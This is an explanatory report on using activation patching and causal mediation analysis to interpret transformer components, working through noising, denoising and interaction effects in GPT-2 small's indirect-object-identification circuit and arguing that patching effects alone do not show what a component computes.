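# Causal mediation through a model component as evidence of what the component computes

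## How activation patching measures mediation in a language model

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Epidemiologists and computer scientists developed it for questions such as how a drug acts on a disease. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings, now use it on language models. They change the value of one internal part, run the model, and measure how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, they often conclude that the part performs a particular computation, such as copying a name, but the measurement alone is not enough evidence for that conclusion.

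### Components and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. At each position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that starts as an encoding of the token there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input ("reads" from it) and adds its result back ("writes" to it), so at any depth the stream is the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits.

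A layer consists of several attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. The MLP block passes the vector at each position separately through a layer of neurons. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a *query* from the current position and a *key* from each position up to it, and the match between the query and the keys determines a weight for each position. Saying that a head "attends" to a position means only that the position has a large weight. The head then computes a *value* vector from each position, takes the weighted average of these vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current position's stream. Separate matrices determine which positions the head takes information from and what information it moves. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Much of this research uses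 GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

A language model's computation forms a graph without loops, in which earlier parts feed later ones. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a causal graph. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first can change the second, and every node between input and output is a possible mediator. The causal graph of a neural network is known exactly because it is the program, whereas in medicine the graph is a hypothesis. The researcher still has to choose how finely to divide the computation, since a node can be a whole layer or a single neuron. A *component* is whatever the researcher treats as one node, and its *activation* is its numerical output on a given input.

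### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The *total effect* of the drug is the difference between how patients fare with it and without it, including any effect of the aspirin. The *natural direct effect* is the difference the drug would make if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The *natural indirect effect* is the difference it would make to withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take, so that any change comes through the aspirin.

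Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, posed the problem of separating direct and indirect effects, and showed that even a randomised crossover trial of the drug cannot do it without special assumptions. This is because the doctor can only learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment by treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Pearl (2013, first published in 2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the definitions above a general form that holds even when causes combine in nonlinear ways, as they do in neural networks. Pearl also extended the idea to effects that travel along any chosen set of paths through a graph.

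Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models to find where gender bias arises in GPT-2. In their worked example, the model is given the prompt "The nurse said that" and assigns "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1, and this rise is the total effect. To get the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". Researchers can run the same sentence through the model as often as they like, under any treatment, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same time.

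They also tested attention heads as mediators, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In GPT-2 small, changing the attention weights of only 10 heads matched the effect of changing them in all 144. When a behaviour depends on so few heads, researchers may be able to study them one by one, and much of the later work has tried to do this.

### Patching, ablation and paths

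The usual form of the experiment today is *activation patching*: replacing a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run. Most of the examples below come from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". This is the *clean* prompt. A *corrupted* prompt matches it closely but calls for a different answer. Here it could be the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

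1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.

The output measure is usually the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda rescale the result:

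$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Scores in between are harder to interpret. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of about 3.56 on IOI sentences, and the difference should be about −3.56 when the two names' roles are exchanged. A patch that brings the logit difference to zero scores 0.5, but it may only have removed the preference for "John" without supplying anything in favour of "Mary".

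Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run is called *denoising*. In *noising*, the researcher patches a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much this weakens the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two procedures test different things. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour in a run on the corrupted prompt. Noising tests whether the behaviour needs that activation in a run on the clean prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats both as estimators of an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, though they can disagree.

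The result depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, because patching can only trace information that differs between the original and corrupted prompts. If the corrupted prompt keeps "Mary and John" but makes Mary the giver instead of John, both the right answer and its place in the sentence change. If it reads "John and Mary ... Mary gave", the right answer changes to "John" but still comes first. Patching would therefore detect a component that carries only the answer's position with the first corrupted prompt, but not with the second. A component that represents only that the text is English, or that a name should come next, has the same activation in all these prompts, so no patch between them will find it, however much the model depends on it.

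*Ablation* is a cruder method that replaces an activation with a fixed value meant to remove its information, which disturbs everything the component carries at once. Zero is the simplest value but an arbitrary one, since later components may rely on the activation's usual average. *Mean ablation* uses that average instead. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which made IOI a standard example, took the mean over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name a head is handling and the fact that one name occurs twice, but keeps the grammar.

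In ordinary patching, the change spreads through everything downstream, so a large effect does not show which route it took. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to isolate the route from a sending head to a receiving component. They first record activations on both the clean and corrupted prompts. They then run the model on the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted activation and every other head frozen at its clean activation, while the MLP blocks recompute, and record the input the receiver would get. Finally, they run the clean prompt again, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Any drop in logit difference must come from the sender's effect on the receiver through paths that include no other head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised this to any set of paths from input to output.

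### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small. They first patched each head's direct route to the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They then looked for heads that affect the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. This gave them a *circuit* of 26 heads in seven groups. A circuit is a set of components and connections said to be responsible for a behaviour. In the table, "John" stands for whichever name the sentence repeats.

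| Group | Heads | What the heads do, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0, less clearly 0.10 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat and where it stood before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, less clearly 5.8, 5.9 | Give the same signal by another route, attending to the word after the first "John" |
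| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, pass that signal to the name movers' queries, which steers their attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend in the same way but lower the logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Ordinarily add little; take over when the name movers are missing |

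Together, these steps form an algorithm a person could follow: find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and say the other. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated.

The descriptions in the right-hand column draw on other evidence as well as path patching. Wang and colleagues supported the word "mover" with two further analyses. They measured the name movers' attention and found that these heads put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary". They then multiplied the encoding of a name by the matrices that determine what a head writes, as if the head attended only to that name. For the name movers, the same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

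Patching one head at a time would have missed much of the circuit. When Zhang and Nanda did this, exchanging the two names and measuring logit difference, only one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate token heads stood out.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking that they had not overlooked any name movers. They *knocked out*, or mean-ablated, all three known name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the model should have failed if these heads produce the answer. When they repeated the path patching in the ablated model, other heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors, and negative name mover 10.7 now *helped* the right answer. They grouped eight of the new heads together, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both,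 11.2 favours the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour, but they did not test this. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages spare capacity.

Knocking out the three heads that contribute most to the answer barely changes it, and the same head can raise or lower the model's preference for "Mary" depending on which other heads are working. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that their method finds which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour but "does not consider what computations they perform". This leaves open what we learn about a head's computation when patching it changes the model's answer.

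## What the measured effect contains, and why it depends on the rest of the model

Noising a component (corrupting it in a clean run) and denoising it (restoring it in a corrupted run) can give very different measured effects, even with the same prompts and output measure. A head may look essential under noising but useless under denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, shows that the two results differ by a term that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

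### Four runs

Call the clean prompt $a$ and the corrupted prompt $a'$, and write $M(a)$ for the activation of a component $M$ on the clean prompt. $Y$ is the output measure. Patching experiments on a single component draw on four runs:

| Run | Prompt | Activation of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Y(a)$ | clean | clean |
| $Y(a')$ | corrupted | corrupted |
| $Y(a, M(a'))$ | clean | corrupted (noising) |
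| $Y(a', M(a))$ | corrupted | clean (denoising) |

The *natural indirect effect* (NIE) is the output lost by noising, and the *pure indirect effect* (PIE) is the output gained by denoising:

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \qquad\qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Both compare the component's clean activation with its corrupted one. In the NIE the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and in the PIE it is processing the corrupted prompt. The *interaction* (INT) is the difference between them:

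$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

So NIE = PIE + INT, and a noising experiment alone measures only this sum. Epidemiologists call INT the mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for it.

The total effect of changing the prompt, $\text{TE} = Y(a) - Y(a')$, splits up in a similar way. Let the *pure direct effect* (PDE) be the effect of changing the prompt while the component keeps its corrupted activation, $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$. Adding the definitions together gives

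$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}.$$

Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but not in general. INT is the difference between the total effect and the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

The term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) means different things in different fields. Pearl's NIE holds the treatment at its reference level, as when the patient goes without the drug. If the corrupted prompt is the reference, this is denoising, so Pearl's NIE is the PIE here. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, also call it the "pure indirect effect". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by distinguishing a "pure" from a "total" natural indirect effect. This report follows Vaidyanathan and colleagues and always uses NIE for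 the effect of noising. When comparing papers, it is safest to ignore the label and check which prompt the model was processing when the component changed.

### When both inputs are needed, and when either will do

The difference is easiest to see when every value is either on or off. Suppose the output depends on a component and on its *bypass*, meaning everything that reaches the output without going through that component. Both are on under the clean prompt and off under the corrupted one.

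| Output | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a')$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both are on (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if either is on (OR) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ½ for each that is on (sum) | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

In the AND case, someone who only denoises will conclude that the component does nothing, and someone who only noises will credit it with the whole behaviour. In the OR case, the conclusions are reversed. Noising and denoising give the same result only when the two contributions add.

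*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells Pearl and Mackenzie's medical example of AND. A drug activates certain proteins in the body, and the drug and the proteins then attack the disease together. Neither works alone, so the PIE (the effect of the activated proteins without the drug) and the PDE (the effect of the drug without the activated proteins) are both zero. The patient still recovers, and the whole effect is INT.

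Heimersheim and Nanda used AND and OR gates to argue that noising and denoising are not mirror images. They also described a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies both word embeddings, the head and the neuron, since corrupting any of them spoils the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel", but "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activation already reflects everything before it in the clean run. In a sequential circuit like this, denoising one component at a time tends to find the late components and miss the early ones they depend on.

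*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalizes this to circuits made of AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs add as in the last row of the table. Noising recovers every input to an AND or ADDER gate but not every input to an OR gate. Denoising recovers every input to an OR or ADDER gate but not every input to an AND gate. A search that uses only one procedure will therefore miss a predictable part of the circuit, and running it on more prompts of the same kind won't recover that part.

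### The bypass in a transformer

Every component of a transformer has a bypass, because layers add to the residual stream and never replace it. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream that enters the layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP block, it is the stream that enters the block. Later layers receive only the sum of the component's output, $h$, and what arrives by the bypass, $r$. With primes marking values on the corrupted prompt, that sum is $r + h$ in the unpatched clean run, $r' + h'$ in the unpatched corrupted run, $r + h'$ in the noising run, and $r' + h$ in the denoising run.

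*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) describes the same structure in a medical example. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if the influence of the antibiotics stayed as it would have been without AZT. We then have to give pneumonia two values at once, using its value without AZT for the path through antibiotics and its value with AZT for its direct path to survival. The paper calls such a variable a *recanting witness*, because it changes its story from one path to the other, and proves that even controlled experiments cannot determine the effect along the chosen paths when there is one. AZT also causes headaches, but in the paper's graph they affect survival only through painkillers, so the same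 question about painkillers can be answered.

In a transformer, the stream that enters a layer is a recanting witness for every component in that layer, since it feeds both the component and the bypass. During denoising, the component's output is what the clean stream would produce, while the bypass carries the corrupted stream. Researchers can still compute the result by running the model on both prompts. But any measurement of the effect through the component requires them to choose which version of the stream the bypass carries. The clean version gives the NIE, and the corrupted version gives the PIE.

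It may seem odd that two contributions which the model merely adds together can interact at all. The interaction arises later, in what the following layers do with the sum. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output measure as a function of the stream $z$ just after the component has added its output. Then

$$\text{INT} = \Psi(r+h) - \Psi(r+h') - \Psi(r'+h) + \Psi(r'+h').$$

If $\Psi$ is affine (a weighted sum of the stream's entries plus a constant), replacing $h'$ with $h$ changes the output by the same amount whatever the bypass carries, and INT is zero. Real transformers are not affine because they turn attention scores into weights with an exponential function, rescale the stream before each layer, and have neurons that respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

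Vaidyanathan and colleagues made this precise. Let $\delta_M = h - h'$ and $\delta_B = r - r'$ be the changes in the component and its bypass. The four streams form the corners of a parallelogram $P$. If $\bar{H}$ is the average over $P$ of the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, which describes how $\Psi$ curves, then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

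In a simple case, the stream is a single number, and the component and the bypass both increase it. If later layers respond only when the two increases together take it past a threshold, $\Psi$ bends upwards and INT is positive, as with AND. If one increase already gives nearly the full response, $\Psi$ flattens out and INT is negative, as with OR.

The inequality also explains why INT tends to grow as the clean and corrupted activations move apart. It is only an upper limit, so distant activations may still have no interaction if the model is close to affine between them. One might then keep INT small by choosing a corrupted prompt very close to the clean one. This works in the IOI task, but it also hides part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the prompts by symmetric token replacement, which exchanges key words for similar ones, INT collapsed and the NIE and PIE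 rankings of heads nearly matched, but all four induction heads fell out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, has the second-largest NIE of all 144 heads when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, which removes the repeated name that the induction heads respond to.

### How much interaction there is in practice

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the ranking by NIE with the ranking by PIE across several tasks and models. The rank correlations ranged from 0.996, which is almost perfect agreement, down to 0.10, which is almost none. So the choice between noising and denoising sometimes barely affects which components look important and sometimes largely determines it. A researcher can't tell which case applies from a single set of noising results.

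They also looked at models built with Tracr, which compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. These models are popular for testing interpretability methods because the programmer knows what each part does. Most of them had almost no INT, so the transformer architecture doesn't force components to interact in this way, and the interaction in trained models may have other causes. Good results on compiled models are therefore little evidence of how well a patching method will handle interaction.

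The most detailed measurements come from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They cover 1,000 prompt pairs, each with a clean sentence and a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. The table shows ten of the circuit's 26 heads, with effects in logit difference and ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
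| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
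| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |

Head 9.9 has the largest PIE in the model. Patching its clean output into a run on unrelated names raises the preference for "Mary" over "John" by 2.575. Removing that output from an otherwise clean run lowers that preference by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. Head 9.6 is second by PIE but third from last by NIE, and corrupting it in a clean run even improves the answer. Yet 9.6 strongly supported the right answer in the path patching by Wang and colleagues, which froze the other heads, whereas ordinary noising lets every later head respond to the change.

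The name movers and the four backup heads that most resemble them all have negative INT, which means that each adds less when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this pattern *backup compensation*.

The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have a PIE close to zero and a positive INT. The S-inhibition heads are similar, though some have a PIE of up to 0.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these mechanisms *context-specific*. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so there is no duplicate to detect. They also don't contain "Mary", so patching in a signal that steers attention away from the repeated name can do little to promote "Mary", because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. We should therefore expect these heads to have a PIE near zero in such a run, even if they do exactly what Wang and colleagues described.

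The two negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. They lower the right answer's score in both kinds of run, but by less in the clean run.

A list of the top 26 heads by either measure would leave out a recognisable part of the circuit. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank 4–12 by PIE but 15–128 by NIE. Eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads fall outside the top 26 by PIE, although all nine are in the top 26 by NIE.

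### Which heads interact with which

A head's INT describes how it interacts with the rest of the model as a whole. To find out which other heads are involved, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the *cross-interaction* of two heads, $\text{xINT}(A,B)$, which is the change in one head's NIE after ablating the other. The loss from ablating both is then

$$\text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A,B).$$

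The cross-interaction has the opposite sign to INT. It is negative if $B$ is useful only while $A$ is working, because ablating $A$ then shrinks the NIE of $B$. It is positive if $B$ can stand in for $A$, because ablating $A$ then makes $B$ matter more.

Some of the results fit Wang and colleagues' account. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have a negative cross-interaction, as expected if the S-inhibition heads use the earlier heads' output. The strongest, −0.503, is between heads 8.6 and 5.5.

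The backup heads fit less well. Three of the four that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have a negative INT, but their NIE is about the same whether or not the name movers are working. Head 10.2 has an INT of −0.07, yet its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 has an INT near zero, yet its effect on the answer changes from −0.36 to 0.24. A negative INT is therefore a poor guide to which heads compensate for the name movers.

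A positive INT is just as ambiguous. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT and depend on the S-inhibition heads, but ablating an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads less helpful and the negative name movers less harmful. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 changes the NIE of head 10.7, a negative name mover, from −1.25 to −0.62.

The same formula works for whole groups of heads. Ablating all 144 attention heads lowers the logit difference *less* than ablating only the circuit's 26. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, and the average gap was 1.08. The gap comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Ablating them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help on average. Ablating them when the circuit is already ablated raises it by 1.08, so their net effect then favours the wrong name. The cross-interaction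 between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52, larger in magnitude than the effect of the other heads on their own. The 118 heads are therefore relevant to the task, but the sign of their average contribution depends on whether the circuit is intact.

### Should researchers try to remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a truly modular description of a component has to explain and control for its interactions. However, each way of removing or reducing INT has a limitation. Reporting only the PIE removes INT by definition, but it misses nearly all the early heads in the IOI circuit. Using closer prompts reduces INT but also hides the induction heads. Treating a group of heads as a single component absorbs the interactions inside the group, but the group still interacts with the rest of the model, as the knockout of the whole circuit showed.

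The remaining option is to measure every interaction separately. There is one interaction term for each subset of two or more components, which makes about 67 million terms for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

The alternative is to treat INT as information. Ikram and VanderWeele made this case in epidemiology, where researchers often regard mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance. One of their examples is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, and the mediated effect is all interaction. A high dose of radiation damages the gonads permanently and causes infertility long after the exposure has ended, so its mediated effect is all pure indirect effect. The difference matters to a doctor because stopping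 the reflux still helps the patient after the inflammation has appeared.

For a language model, computing INT takes one extra patched run per component if the researcher has already noised it. A large positive value indicates that the component's contribution depends on something else in the clean run. A large negative value indicates that noising has understated what the component can do. Cross-interactions can also correct an existing account. Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and described the early MLP blocks as a chain in which most blocks rely on those before them. In a pure chain, all the cross-interactions should be negative, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive ones between block 2 and each of blocks 1 and 3. Ablating block 1 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.374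 and ablating block 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum. Blocks 1 and 2 therefore partly compensate for each other's loss, which the chain description had missed.

INT is easier to interpret in the IOI results than it will usually be, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues give three reasons. The prompts with unrelated names were designed to isolate the handling of repeated names. The circuit contains groups of heads with distinct functions, which one can't assume for other models and tasks. And Wang and colleagues had already found the backup heads by ablating heads in groups, which gave an independent description to compare the INT values with. Where a function is spread across many components, INT will mix several relationships together. In a new model, INT can show that a head's effect depends on other components, but, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues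 acknowledge, working out which ones and why still takes experiments on combinations of components.

Effects also vary within a single task. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean, even though every sentence comes from the same few templates. Heimersheim and Nanda limit any patching result to the distribution of prompts used to measure it. The four runs show that the result also depends on the state of the other components. Head 9.9 adds 2.575 on average when the rest of GPT-2 small is processing three unrelated names, and 0.294 when the rest is processing the clean sentence. Both figures are correct, but an effect size is incomplete unless it is reported with the state of the other components.

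## The gap between mattering for a behaviour and computing something

Even if we measured the effect of head 9.9 in every possible state of the other components, we would know only how much it changes the preference for "Mary" in each state, not what it computes. It might copy the name itself, or it might only make some later component copy it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate *causal relevance* from *causal role* in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role, or *computational role*, is which information it takes in, what operation it performs and how later components use the result.

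### Four claims about a component

A statement like "head 9.9 moves the name to the end of the prompt" combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means for a name mover | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The component matters | Changing the head changes the preference for "Mary" | Patching or ablation |
| It carries certain information | The head's output depends on which name is the answer, and the model relies on that difference | Patches that change only the name, and change the answer to match |
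| It performs a certain operation | The head takes the name from the position it attends to and writes it at the end | Changes to the head's inputs, with its output changing as the operation predicts |
| Later components use its output in a certain way | What the head writes raises the logit of that name | Changes to one route out of the head, with a measurement of what the receiver does |

Researchers often support claims about what information a component carries with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the component's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond isn't using the word for anything. Hu and colleagues cite work that shows the same gap in human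 vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

Millière and Buckner give three conditions for saying that an activation represents a feature. The activation must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only the first condition. Patching can help with the other two because it can deliberately give a component the wrong value. If a head receives "Tom" in a sentence about Mary and the model then answers "Tom", the model is relying on the head for the name.

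A component can also carry a result without producing it. On Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit, the name movers carry the right name to the end of the prompt, but the S-inhibition heads steer them towards it. So although the name movers' output contains the answer, it would be wrong to say that they determine which name is the indirect object.

### Where the usual inference fails

The usual argument from patching to computation has two premises and a conclusion:

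1. Patching component $M$ changes how well the model performs a task.
2. The task requires operation $f$.
3. Therefore $M$ computes $f$.

The experiment establishes the first premise. The second is often doubtful, since a model may solve a task in a way researchers haven't thought of. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Pulling out a calculator's battery stops it from adding, and the task requires adding, but the battery doesn't add. Besides computing $f$, a model has to deliver the inputs, start the operation at the right time and pass on the result, and damage to any of these steps can spoil the answer.

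Neuroscientists have met the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches where brief silencing immediately disrupts singing. Destroying the region permanently also impairs singing at first, but the singing then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the regions downstream, so the effect on singing doesn't isolate what the silenced region does.

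The argument also needs the premise that no component with a different role would have produced the same patching result. To support this premise, a researcher has to name the rival roles and find an intervention whose result would depend on which role the component has. Hu and colleagues recommend using the proposed operation to predict where and when an effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

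### A carrier and a switch

Imagine a model in which two heads produce the answer. Head A carries the name to be output. Head B carries no name and only switches A on when the sentence calls for one. Let $s$ be 1 when B is on and 0 when it is off. If A carries the name $n$, then

$$\text{logit}(n) = 3s,$$

and every other name has a logit of 0. The clean prompt calls for "Mary", so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3. The corrupted prompt mentions the same people but doesn't call for a name, so B is off and the difference is 0.

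Patching B's corrupted activation into the clean run switches A off, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 0. Patching in A's corrupted activation instead removes the name, and the difference falls by the same amount. Denoising doesn't distinguish the heads either. Patching B's clean activation into the corrupted run switches A on, and A retrieves "Mary" from the sentence. Patching in A's clean activation supplies "Mary" directly. Either patch restores the difference to 3. The NIE and PIE are therefore 3 for both heads, and INT is 0.

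More tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish head A from head B. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (Jones and Kording, 2019) lists four kinds of evidence that together make it believable that neurons mediate a behaviour. The neurons' activity correlates with the stimulus and the behaviour, the behaviour disappears without them, activating them produces it, and no parallel pathway shows the same activity. Both heads pass all four tests and both are mediators, although only one of them carries a name.

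A third prompt can tell them apart. It also calls for a name, so B is on, but the right name is "Tom".

| Patch into the clean run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit of "Tom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A from the corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B from the corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A from the "Tom" prompt | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Head B from the "Tom" prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 |

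Only patching A changes the answer to "Tom". B has the same activation in both prompts, so patching it does nothing. The researcher has to record the logit of "Tom" to see what A has done, because the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 0 whether the patch replaces the name or merely removes it.

This is a simple *interchange intervention*, a patch whose result a hypothesis predicts. It shows that A carries the name, but not that A selected it, because an earlier head might have selected "Mary" and passed it to A. Testing that would require changing A's inputs one at a time.

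GPT-2 small has a similar division of labour. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) used pairs of prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but her position differs. They patched a single direction in the residual stream from one prompt into the other, at the end of the prompt and just after the S-inhibition heads, which write to that direction. If the direction carried the name, the patch should have changed nothing, but the model gave the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. The direction carries a position, which the name movers use to find a name, so it does more than switch them on. Someone who knew only that patching it changed the answer could easily have mistaken it for the name itself.

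### What a patching result identifies

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this problem in the language of causal inference. An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer a question if computed exactly. For ordinary patching, it is the average, over a given set of prompts, of the change in an output measure when a component takes its value from another run. Estimating this average more precisely doesn't answer the separate question of what operation the component performs.

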